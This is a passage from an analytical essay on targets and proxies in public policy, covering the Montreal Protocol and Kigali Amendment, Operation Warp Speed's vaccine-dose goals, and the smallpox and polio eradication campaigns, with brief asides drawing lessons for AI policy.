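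China and India refused to join without financial help. They expected hundreds of millions of households to buy their first refrigerator, and rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both soon did.

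The fund is still necessary because developing countries have further cuts to make. The technology panel estimated that they would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that governments had provided a record $965 million for the previous three years. In Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier budgets. The Ozone Secretariat considers this adequate, but it is little more than half of the panel's lower estimate.

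### Did the targets cause the cuts?

Like Apollo, the treaty followed an alarm. In May 1985, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, a loss that nobody had predicted. Scientists still disagreed about the cause when governments signed the treaty in September 1987. The decisive evidence that chlorine was responsible, collected by aircraft that flew into the ozone hole, came out weeks later. The discovery of the loss probably helped the negotiations, but proof that CFCs caused it can explain only the later decisions to strengthen the treaty.

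The chemical industry's position had also begun to shift. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when it no longer expected new regulation. In 1986 it resumed the research and backed international limits. It told regulators that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Without regulation there would be no market, because the substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs. Some historians conclude, perhaps rightly, that DuPont supported the treaty because it expected to profit from the new chemicals. But it did not yet support a phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well, and before the end of the month DuPont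 announced that it would stop making CFCs.

In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the treaty had mostly codified what governments were going to do anyway. They studied the cuts that about 60 countries made in their CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989, before the first limits could have had much effect. Many had already made deeper cuts than the treaty would require until years later. Richer countries and those with more political freedom tended to cut more, as the economists expected if each government was weighing only its own costs and benefits. They concluded that the treaty might be more a symbol than a true case of cooperation.

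In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country took part. A government that believed these estimates had reason to make the cuts without a treaty.

But a deadline can cause cuts before it arrives. A company that learned in 1987 that its CFC supply would shrink had good reason to redesign its products at once, and Murdoch and Sandler's data cannot separate that response from cuts the company would have made without a treaty. Their study also stops in 1989, so it cannot show whether, without the treaty, governments would have gone from 50% cuts to 100% or India would have stopped using CFCs in 2010.

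The 1970s offer a rough comparison. After Molina and Rowland's warning, the United States and a few other countries banned CFCs in most spray cans, without any international schedule. World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years, but other uses then grew, and by 1987 production had almost returned to its 1974 peak. Alarm and national bans had not kept production down, although the alarm was also weaker in the 1970s because nobody had yet seen an ozone hole.

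Eugenie Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, tested the claim that governments agreed to the treaty only because substitutes were already available. If that were true, research on substitutes should have been well advanced by 1987. She compared the number of patents and scientific articles that mentioned CFC substitutes with the number that mentioned other industrial chemicals, mostly hazardous air pollutants, that the treaty did not affect. The two groups followed similar trends before 1987. Afterwards, patents and articles on the substitutes rose by several hundred per cent relative to the comparison group.

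Dugoua's comparison is better evidence than either side can get from the negotiating history, because it estimates what would have happened without the treaty. However, the ozone hole made the news just two years before the treaty, which gave chemists a reason to study CFC substitutes but not other pollutants. The comparison therefore measures some of the effect of that alarm along with the effect of the treaty. Patents that mention a chemical also don't show that it works in a refrigerator.

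Her results and those of Murdoch and Sandler are compatible if the treaty mattered more as time went on. The first target probably required little of the rich countries that cut early. But chemical companies learned from it that a market for substitutes was coming, and the substitutes then made the stricter targets of 1990 and 1992 affordable. The treaty probably had its largest effect in developing countries, which received money to switch and would have lost access to supplies if they had stayed out.

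### What ODP left out

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and have an ODP of zero. Under the treaty, a switch to HFCs counted as a complete cut. But HFCs are greenhouse gases, and a kilogram of HFC-134a, long the standard gas in car air conditioners, warms the climate as much as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

The switch to HFCs still helped the climate at first, because CFCs cause even more warming. Suppose the invented country replaces its 6,000 tonnes of CFC-12 with the same amount of HFC-134a. By the treaty's warming factors, its consumption falls from the equivalent of 65 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to 8.6 million, a cut of 87%. But in 2016 the world's HFC consumption was rising by 10 to 15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). If the country's consumption grew at that rate, it would lose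 the climate gain within 15 to 21 years.

This resembled Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of the unmeasured task rather than Goodhart's law, because ODP tonnes remained a good measure of damage to the ozone layer throughout. A treaty cap on AI training compute could likewise push developers towards improving models by methods the cap does not cover.

In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added a second measure. It weights each HFC by its warming effect and sets a separate phase-down schedule:

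| Countries | First limit | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

By the Ozone Secretariat's count, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified the amendment. Almost all parties have met their first targets. The secretariat projects that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, but it is early to credit the amendment with the peak, since most developing countries only reached their first limit in 2024. Their baseline also depends on their consumption in 2020 to 2022, years that came after they agreed to it, so they could raise their later allowance by using more HFCs before and during those years. Developed countries had no such opportunity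 with the 1986 baseline.

A second omission affects the ozone layer itself. Chemical plants use some ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, the raw material for other products such as plastics. The Ozone Secretariat's copy of the 1987 text counted feedstock as production, but the parties excluded it in 1990, so a country can meet every target in the treaty and still contribute to a delay in the ozone layer's recovery. The parties assumed that only about 0.5% would escape and that the industry would need less feedstock over time, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), but neither assumption held. The researchers calculate that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level in 2066 with 0.5% leakage, but not until 2073 with the leakage they consider realistic, as MIT reports.

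### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric chemist at a US government laboratory, and his colleagues used air samples from remote stations around the world to show that somebody was probably still making it. CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate, so its concentration should have kept falling steadily. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012, which implied that yearly emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or 25%.

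Montzka's group found that an increase of this size was unlikely to result from old foam, which releases CFC-11 when builders demolish a house, or from a change in air currents, which can make concentrations fall more slowly. The gap in CFC-11 concentrations between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and the pattern of other pollutants at a station in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

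The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam makers in China, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues confirmed much of this by tracing pollution measured at one station in South Korea and one in Japan back along the wind. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase accounted for 40 to 60% of the global rise. The researchers couldn't locate the rest, partly because much of the world has no station close enough to detect it.

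China's government raided factories and tightened its controls, and emissions fell. By January 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel had found a significant decline since 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023). The treaty had no inspectors, but scientists who did not depend on the governments' reports checked emissions by sampling the air. They could do this because CFC-11 has no natural source, mixes through the whole atmosphere and can be measured by anyone with the right instrument.

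A similar gap has opened for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories create as a by-product of making HCFC-22. Measured emissions are well above what governments report. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. They also discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. Two months earlier, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) had warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

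### The state of the ozone layer

The amount of ozone-depleting gas in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. It has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The same bulletin cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which found that if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), was due at the end of 2026. Press reports in November 2026 already gave a later Antarctic date, the 2070s, including The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

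The 2025 ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres during the peak season. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong ring of winds around the South Pole and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. If chlorine levels had been as high as in 2000, the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

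Consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals is only a proxy for the state of the ozone layer, but governments control it directly and can see within a year whether it has fallen. If the negotiators had chosen the size of the ozone hole as their target instead, changes in the weather would have made governments look successful in 2025 and negligent in 2026. Even if the weather had no effect, governments would have waited decades to see whether the cuts had worked, because CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for about a century.

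### The contrast with 1.5 °C

The Paris Agreement of 2015 does include a target for the outcome itself. Governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Scientists can measure global temperature, though the agreement doesn't specify which years count as pre-industrial or how long the average must stay above the limit before it counts as passed. A more serious weakness is that no country has a duty to deliver any particular part of the result. Each government writes its own pledge and must report on it, but the agreement doesn't oblige it to meet that pledge. If the world passes 1.5 °C, nobody can single out a country that broke the limit, whereas under the Montreal Protocol a country that consumes more than its allowance is in breach whatever the others do.

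A year before Paris, the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel urged governments in *Nature* to abandon the older 2 °C goal. They thought it was effectively out of reach and let politicians pretend to act while doing little. They also considered temperature a poor guide because it had barely risen since 1998 while the oceans kept absorbing heat. They proposed tracking several "vital signs" of the planet, including ocean heat and the concentration of carbon dioxide, and turning a global goal for concentrations into specific tasks for each government.

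The climate physicist Stefan Rahmstorf replied that they had misread a short fluctuation. He argued that global temperature follows the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted and is closely linked to the damage that people care about. Ocean heat would be a worse target because it responds slowly to emissions.

Rahmstorf was right about the fluctuation. Global temperature set new records in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, put 2024 at 1.60 °C above the pre-industrial level and 2025 at 1.47 °C, and 2023 to 2025 was the first three-year period to average above 1.5 °C. Most scientists judge the Paris limit by an average over about twenty years, so the world has not formally passed it, but Copernicus expects it to do so around the end of this decade. Victor and Kennel's complaint about responsibility has held up better than their complaint about temperature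 as a measure. The 1.5 °C goal has given scientists and campaigners a standard for judging national plans, and projected warming has fallen since 2015. But the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would still lead to about 2.8 °C by 2100.

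## Operation Warp Speed: 300 million vaccine doses

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, ran under that name from May 2020 to January 2021. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense managed it together, and Moncef Slaoui, a former head of research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, led the scientific work. The programme's target, like the Montreal Protocol's, was a proxy, because officials counted doses rather than the illness and death they wanted to prevent.

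In December 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized two Covid-19 vaccines, only eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. According to BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021), sceptics could point out when the programme began that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever gone from discovery to approval in under four years.

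### How the target changed

HHS's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* gave the programme's goal as to "produce and deliver 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccines", with the first doses available by January 2021. The Defense Department's web page *Operation Warp Speed* dated this goal to the White House announcement of 15 May 2020.

Both departments used that wording by the end of 2020, but officials had earlier promised more. BioPharma-Reporter's *US outlines plan for readying coronavirus vaccine by start of 2021* (2020), published three days after the launch, described the aim as an effective vaccine by January 2021 and gave no number of doses. At the launch, Slaoui had said he expected "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020. In June officials said 300 million doses should be available by January but guaranteed nothing, according to FDAnews' *Administration Pledges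 300 Million Vaccine Doses Through Operation Warp Speed*. In August Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as quoted in *Invited commentary*, of tens of millions of doses from the end of 2020 and as many as 300 million by mid-2021.

The target stayed at 300 million doses, but its deadline moved from January to the middle of 2021 and then disappeared. In the final wording, the date applies only to the first doses, so a programme that delivered a small batch in January and the rest five years later would have met the target. The loose wording probably did little harm inside the programme, because the contracts set their own amounts and dates. The two companies with authorized vaccines had to supply 200 million doses by 31 March 2021, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits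 federal programmes for Congress.

### Running the steps in parallel

A company normally develops a vaccine one step at a time. It tests the vaccine in animals, then in fewer than 100 healthy people (phase 1), then in up to a few hundred (phase 2), and finally in thousands who may catch the disease (phase 3). Each step costs more than the last, so the company waits for good results before it pays for the next one and usually builds most of its factory capacity at the end.

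Warp Speed's managers chose 14 candidates from more than 100, planned to keep seven or eight, and publicly backed six. They looked for promising early data, but each candidate also had to be able to start phase 3 trials between July and November 2020, and its maker had to show that it could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The dose target ruled out any vaccine that was slow to make, even if it worked well. All six vaccines could be made without growing the coronavirus itself, which saved time and avoided a safety risk.

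The companies then overlapped the trials. One told GAO that it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time took three weeks. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. At least half of the six companies began injecting volunteers before completing certain animal studies, relying on data from similar vaccines or doing the studies at the same time. One company did not look for the lowest dose that worked, accepting that it might use more vaccine than necessary. This saved time in the trials, but if a smaller dose would have worked, the same factories could have supplied more people.

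HHS paid for factories to start production before the phase 3 results came in, but no company skipped the large phase 3 trial. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much time this early start can save. Starting immediately brings the vaccine forward by the time needed to prepare the factory or the time left until approval, whichever is shorter. In early 2020, approval was more than six months away and the industry considered six months an aggressive schedule for preparing a factory, so the paper puts the possible saving at about six months. For the leading candidates later that year, it was nearer three months.

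Money alone could not prevent delays, because factories worldwide were ordering the same supplies. One American plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. The government used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to put its vaccine suppliers' orders ahead of other customers'. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory construction, and the State Department sped up visas for technicians coming to install equipment.

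### Who paid if a vaccine failed

Slaoui told BioCentury that the government took on 80 to 100% of the financial risk for five of the six companies. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, received $430 million in April 2020 for clinical trials and other development work. In August it won a $1.2 billion contract for 100 million doses at $12.25 each. The government paid as Moderna reached production milestones, whether or not the FDA had authorized the vaccine. Sanofi and AstraZeneca received contracts for 100 million doses on similar terms, worth $1.8 billion and $1.2 billion respectively. The FDA never authorized either company's vaccine.

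Ahuja and colleagues explain why paying only for vaccines that work can cost a government more than paying for factories directly. In an invented example, a factory costs $1 billion, and one company has an 80% chance of success while another has 25%. To break even on average, the stronger company needs $1.25 billion if it succeeds and the weaker one needs $4 billion. A government that wants both factories but can't tell the companies apart must offer each $4 billion, and will pay $4.2 billion on average. It could build both factories itself for $2 billion. The economists recommend paying somewhat less than the full cost of a factory, so that companies with no realistic chance stay away, and adding some reward for speed.

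According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), Moderna's contract contained such a reward. The company would receive an extra $3 per dose, or $300 million in all, if the FDA authorized its vaccine by 31 January 2021. Moderna beat the deadline by six weeks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a buyer who cannot check quality should avoid a bonus for speed, but here the FDA checked quality before Moderna could earn the bonus.

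### What Pfizer took from the programme

Pfizer, which developed its vaccine with the German company BioNTech, took no Warp Speed money for research, trials or factories. In July 2020 it agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, to be paid only after the vaccine was authorized and delivered. Unlike the other five companies, it did not let officials work inside its plants. It also did not agree to license its vaccine to another manufacturer if Pfizer stopped production, but it accepted help with supplies and distribution. Pfizer's chief executive later said the company was not part of Warp Speed.

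The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, a week before Moderna's. A large company could evidently develop a vaccine just as quickly without the US government's development money. But Pfizer still had public support, because Germany's government had granted its partner BioNTech up to €375 million, and the US order guaranteed a buyer for any vaccine that worked.

Pfizer's example is weaker evidence about volume. The company built factories at its own risk, but not enough to supply the world in 2021, and in late 2020 it argued that earlier investment in its supply chain would have let it expand faster. The programme therefore probably affected the number of doses more than the date of the first one.

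### Why six candidates

If $n$ candidates each have a chance $p$ of success and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

*Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* estimates that a vaccine candidate in early development has historically had about a 7% chance of reaching the market. At that rate, six candidates would produce at least one success only 35% of the time. Warp Speed's candidates had better odds because they were further along in development and the government was paying for their factories.

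But the six candidates' failures were related. If no vaccine could have stopped the virus, all six would have failed, and a fault in the mRNA method would have ruined both Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines. Ahuja and colleagues account for this by setting four conditions for each candidate's success. As of August 2020, they assumed a 90% chance that a Covid-19 vaccine was feasible at all. They then gave the candidate's platform, or general method, a 60% chance of working for mRNA, which no approved vaccine had used, and 80% for viral vectors and protein vaccines. They gave its particular version of that method an 80% chance, and the candidate itself a 50% chance if it was in phase 3. Success also meant reaching large-scale production quickly. An mRNA candidate in phase 3 therefore had a chance of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 22%, and each of the others about 29%.

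Warp Speed backed two candidates on each of the three platforms. Suppose that all six were in phase 3 and that each pair used the same version of its method. If any vaccine is feasible, the chance that at least one of the two mRNA candidates succeeds is 0.6 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5²), or 36%. For each of the other pairs it is 48%. The chance of at least one success is then

$$0.9\times\left[1-(1-0.36)(1-0.48)(1-0.48)\right]\approx 74\%$$

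The table compares this with the answer for unrelated failures and with other ways to choose.

| Candidates | Unrelated failures | Related failures |
|---|---|---|
| One viral vector vaccine | 29% | 29% |
| Six mRNA vaccines | 77% | 43% |
| Two on each of three platforms | 84% | 74% |

Adding more mRNA vaccines could never have raised the chance above about 43%, because all of them could fail for the same reason. If their failures were independent, six mRNA vaccines would have been almost as good a bet as the mixed portfolio. Slaoui and Hepburn had planned eight candidates on four platforms, according to Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. A fourth pair with the same odds as the protein vaccines would have raised the chance to about 82%. The real odds in August 2020 were lower than all of these figures, since some of the six vaccines in the mixed portfolio had not yet reached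 phase 3.

By mid-2022 the FDA had authorized four of the six candidates. Ahuja and colleagues concede that they may have been too pessimistic, or that the world may have been lucky. They had given mRNA the lowest odds of success of the three platforms, but it produced the first two vaccines. A government that had backed only the platforms that looked more likely to succeed would have had no authorized vaccine of its own in December 2020.

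### The FDA as a separate judge

Producing 300 million doses would have been easy if nobody had checked whether they worked. The FDA set that test separately. In June 2020 it told companies that a vaccine should have an efficacy of at least 50%, and that the lower end of the statistical range around the result should be above 30%. In a trial that gives the vaccine to half of the volunteers and a placebo to the rest, efficacy is

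$$1-\frac{\text{cases among the vaccinated}}{\text{cases in the placebo group}}$$

Pfizer's trial found 8 cases among the vaccinated and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95%. Moderna's result was almost as good.

In October 2020 the FDA began requiring companies to wait until at least half of their trial volunteers were two months past their last dose before applying for an emergency authorization, a temporary permission that comes before a full licence. Most side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. The rule made it practically impossible to authorize a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November.

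In August, President Trump accused FDA officials of trying to delay results until after the election. The next day the agency authorized a treatment with blood plasma from recovered patients, and its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, exaggerated the benefit and then apologized. The White House delayed the two-month rule for about two weeks. FDA staff published it anyway, in briefing papers for the agency's outside advisers, and the White House then cleared the official version. Trump called the rule a "political hit job". On 11 December, the day after the advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour of Pfizer's vaccine, newspapers reported that Trump's chief of staff had told Hahn to authorize it that day or resign. Hahn disputed the report. Slaoui told BioCentury that the administration had "not interfered at all" with the discovery, development or manufacture of the vaccines.

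The FDA kept its standard, but it was not fully independent. It belongs to HHS, which was also running Warp Speed, and the president can dismiss its commissioner. Outside advisers and the drug companies helped it keep that standard. Nine of the companies had publicly promised in September not to apply before they had phase 3 data. The companies would have had trouble selling a vaccine that people thought politicians had approved.

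Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine without this kind of test in August 2020, after trials on 76 people, so it was first only by date. The vaccine's developers later reported an efficacy of about 92%, though other scientists questioned their data. Even if that figure is right, nobody could have known it in August. Calls for a Warp Speed for AI also tend to leave out an accepted test of this kind.

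Even a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers is too small to detect very rare harms. In April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six of the millions of people who had received it developed a rare type of blood clot.

### Doses made and people vaccinated

The programme met its final target for the first doses and missed most of the more ambitious ones.

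| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First doses available | January 2021 | Met: vaccinations began on 14 December 2020 |
| "A few hundred million" doses | End of 2020 | Missed by a factor of about ten |
| 20 million people vaccinated | End of 2020 | Missed: about 2.8 million injections reported |
| 300 million doses (June 2020 version) | January 2021 | Missed: 63.7 million released by 31 January |
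| Up to 300 million doses (August 2020 version) | Mid-2021 | Met: about 300 million delivered by early May |

In early December 2020, Slaoui and other officials said that 20 million Americans could be vaccinated by the end of the month. On 30 December, the CDC reported that the government had distributed 12.4 million doses and that 2.8 million people had received one. The true number vaccinated was somewhat higher because clinics reported late, but most of the distributed doses were still in storage.

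Slaoui said in January that vaccination was running at a third to a half of the planned rate. The programme had divided the doses among the states by population and shipped them to about 70,000 addresses that the states chose. He had assumed a hospital that asked for 900 doses was ready to vaccinate 900 people. Many hospitals were not, partly because a winter surge of Covid-19 patients was overwhelming their staff. State and local officials told GAO that they often did not know how many doses would arrive or when.

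The June 2020 version of HHS's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* promised that plans and infrastructure for distribution would be ready before any vaccine was. In September GAO recommended that HHS set a timetable for a national plan. The states estimated they needed about $8.4 billion for vaccinations, but by mid-December they had received about $340 million. Congress did not approve the rest until the end of the month. By then the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this neglect of work that did not count toward the target, but the programme's leaders also had a principled reason for leaving vaccination to the states, which knew their own hospitals and pharmacies better.

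President Biden, who took office in January 2021, set a target for injections instead: 100 million in his first 100 days. The country reached it on day 58. The target was easy, since health workers were already giving close to a million injections a day when he took office, but it measured something closer to the outcome. By 27 March, they had given 82% of the doses the government had distributed.

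Reluctance to be vaccinated was a more lasting problem. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who would definitely or probably get a vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, during the months of political pressure on the FDA. It later recovered only partly. Daily vaccinations peaked in April 2021 and then fell, although doses were free and increasingly plentiful. The country reached Biden's goal of at least one dose for 70% of adults a month after his 4 July deadline. The health research organization KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 of the American deaths from Covid-19 between June 2021 and March 2022. More doses would have done little for these people, because vaccines were already available to them.

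### Other explanations for the speed

Much of the scientific work was finished before Warp Speed set its target. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* recounts that Moderna and government scientists settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after China shared the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, two months before Warp Speed began. The scientists worked quickly because they had studied a related coronavirus, MERS, for years and knew which protein to copy and how to hold it in the right shape. The Defense Department had also been funding Moderna's mRNA research since 2013.

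An earlier vaccine target lacked such a foundation. In 1997 President Bill Clinton called for an AIDS vaccine within ten years and compared the goal to Kennedy's Moon landing. There is still no AIDS vaccine, because HIV mutates quickly and evades the immune system, and nobody has found a way to overcome this. But Clinton's initiative created the government's Vaccine Research Center, whose scientists later helped design Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine.

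High infection rates also shortened the trials. A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have fallen ill, and Pfizer planned its final analysis for 164 cases. It announced its first results on 9 November 2020 with 94 cases, and by 18 November it had 170. If the virus had been spreading half as fast, those last cases would have taken about twice as long to appear. A few years earlier, the Zika epidemic faded while researchers were testing a vaccine, and too few volunteers caught the virus to show whether the vaccine worked.

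Money clearly mattered, and the dose target influenced how officials spent it. In February 2021, Ahuja and colleagues estimated that the United States would finish vaccinating in July 2021 with the factories it had built in advance, and in October without them. They valued the difference at $390 billion, many times what the programme had cost. With the larger investment they recommended, the country would have finished in March. These figures come from a model by economists who had argued for such investment since early in the pandemic. The model also assumes that people would take doses as fast as companies could make them, which stopped being true in the spring.

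As with Apollo, the target's effect is therefore hard to separate from the effects of the alarm and the money. The target probably had little effect on the design of the vaccines or the length of the trials. It most likely had its largest effect on manufacturing, because an official who must deliver 300 million doses, rather than just "support vaccine research", has to order vials and factories before knowing which vaccine will work.

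### Later assessments

Researchers still disagree about how many lives the vaccines saved. In 2022 Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines had prevented at least 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues put the number at about 2.5 million through October 2024, mainly because they assumed that the virus would have killed a smaller share of the people it infected. The number of doses is known much more precisely than the number of deaths they prevented.

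The American government has since reduced its support for mRNA, the technology behind the first two vaccines. In August 2025 HHS, then under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Kennedy said that these vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections like Covid-19 and flu, a claim that many vaccine scientists disputed. A month later he agreed at a Senate hearing that Trump deserved a Nobel Prize for Operation Warp Speed.

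## Smallpox and polio: the same target, met once and missed once

The World Health Organization (WHO) has led vaccination campaigns against both smallpox and polio, each aimed at zero cases. The smallpox campaign set a ten-year goal in 1967, and the last naturally occurring case was in October 1977. The polio campaign began in 1988 with a deadline of 2000. It has cut cases by more than 99% but is still running, and wild poliovirus paralysed more people in 2026 than in 2025. Zero cases was the outcome people wanted, not a proxy for it like Operation Warp Speed's doses.

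### How the smallpox campaign changed its measure

WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, first adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959, after a Soviet deputy health minister told it that ten years would be enough. Governments contributed little money, and little happened for seven years. In 1966 the assembly approved special funds for a stronger programme that would start on 1 January 1967 and finish within ten years. Smallpox was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year in 31 countries.

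Most countries began by trying to vaccinate at least 80% of their people. This target measured input, but it had a reasonable basis. Suppose a smallpox patient would infect five people if nobody were immune. If vaccinators reach 80% of the population evenly, four of those five are protected and the patient infects only one. With slightly higher coverage, each patient infects fewer than one person on average and the outbreak dies out.

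The weak point is the assumption that vaccination is spread evenly. If nine-tenths of a town's people lived in districts with 88% coverage and the rest in a district with 8%, the town's average would be exactly 80%. But if people mostly met their neighbours, a patient in the neglected district would infect 4.6 others, almost as many as with no vaccination. In 1967, about 90% of people in the Nigerian town of Abakaliki had been vaccinated, but smallpox still spread among members of a church that refused vaccination. A vaccination quota also gives staff a reason to go back to schools and markets, where they can vaccinate many people quickly, instead of looking for the families they have missed.

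The alternative emerged in December 1966, when smallpox broke out in eastern Nigeria and William Foege, an American doctor working there, had too little vaccine for a mass campaign. He asked missionaries with two-way radios to find out which villages had cases. His team then vaccinated people in those villages and in the places the infected families were likely to visit. Within about six months, smallpox had disappeared from the region, though fewer than half its people had been vaccinated. D. A. Henderson, who led the global campaign, recalled in Healio (2013) that Foege and his Nigerian colleagues had found smallpox much less contagious than many believed.

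The method, known as surveillance and containment, suited smallpox. Patients rarely infected anyone before their rash appeared, and they mostly infected people who lived with them or nursed them. About two weeks usually passed between a patient's rash and the rash of someone they had infected, so teams had time to act, and vaccination could still protect someone a few days after exposure. Managers in West and Central Africa adopted the method from 1968 and recorded their last case in May 1970, well before their deadline at the end of 1971.

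Containment was only partly responsible for eradicating smallpox. WHO's 1966 plan already called for weekly case reports as well as vaccination, and the African programmes kept vaccinating everyone they could. Henderson opposed colleagues who wanted to drop mass vaccination entirely, pointing out that many countries had eliminated smallpox before 1967. But managers now judged the work differently, and counted a district with high vaccination coverage and continuing outbreaks as a failure.

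Local officials could make case counts look good by not reporting outbreaks. In October 1973 health workers in northern India began searching villages for patients, showing people a picture of a child with smallpox. The first searches in two states found about 10,000 cases, many times the number officials had been reporting. Reported cases therefore rose sharply just as the programme improved. India later paid a reward to anyone who reported a case, and its last case occurred in May 1975.

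The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill about ten months after the ten-year deadline. International commissions then checked that countries had kept searching for at least two years without finding a case, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980.

### Polio's moving date

The World Health Assembly's *Global eradication of poliomyelitis by the year 2000* (1988) set the deadline for polio in its title. Polio was then paralysing about 350,000 people a year in 125 countries, according to Vaccines Today (2019). By late 2002, WHO's *Polio News* was calling for an end to transmission by the end of 2003. WHO's polio director, Aidan O'Leary, told Ravelo (2021) that "the only yardstick for an eradication program is zero." That year, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that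 runs the campaign, planned to certify the end of wild poliovirus by the end of 2026.

GPEI (2024) has since moved the date to the end of 2027 for type 1, the only wild type still circulating. It set a separate date of the end of 2029 for type 2 strains that descend from the vaccine. The 2027 date already looks unrealistic, because certifiers have usually waited about three years after the last detected wild virus before declaring a region free of it, and Pakistan confirmed a new case on 4 December 2026.

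The table combines WHO's weekly counts, as republished by the Czech public health institute SZÚ (2026), with later press reports for wild poliovirus in 2026.

| Year | Paralysed by wild poliovirus | Paralysed by vaccine-derived poliovirus |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 529 |
| 2024 | 99 | 463 |
| 2025 | 52 | 245 |
| 2026 | At least 54 by early December | 95 by late July |

By 25 October 2026, Afghanistan had 42 of the year's wild polio cases, twice its total for 2025, according to ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026). Pakistan had 12, down from 31, according to Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026). The world total had fallen as low as 6 in 2021.

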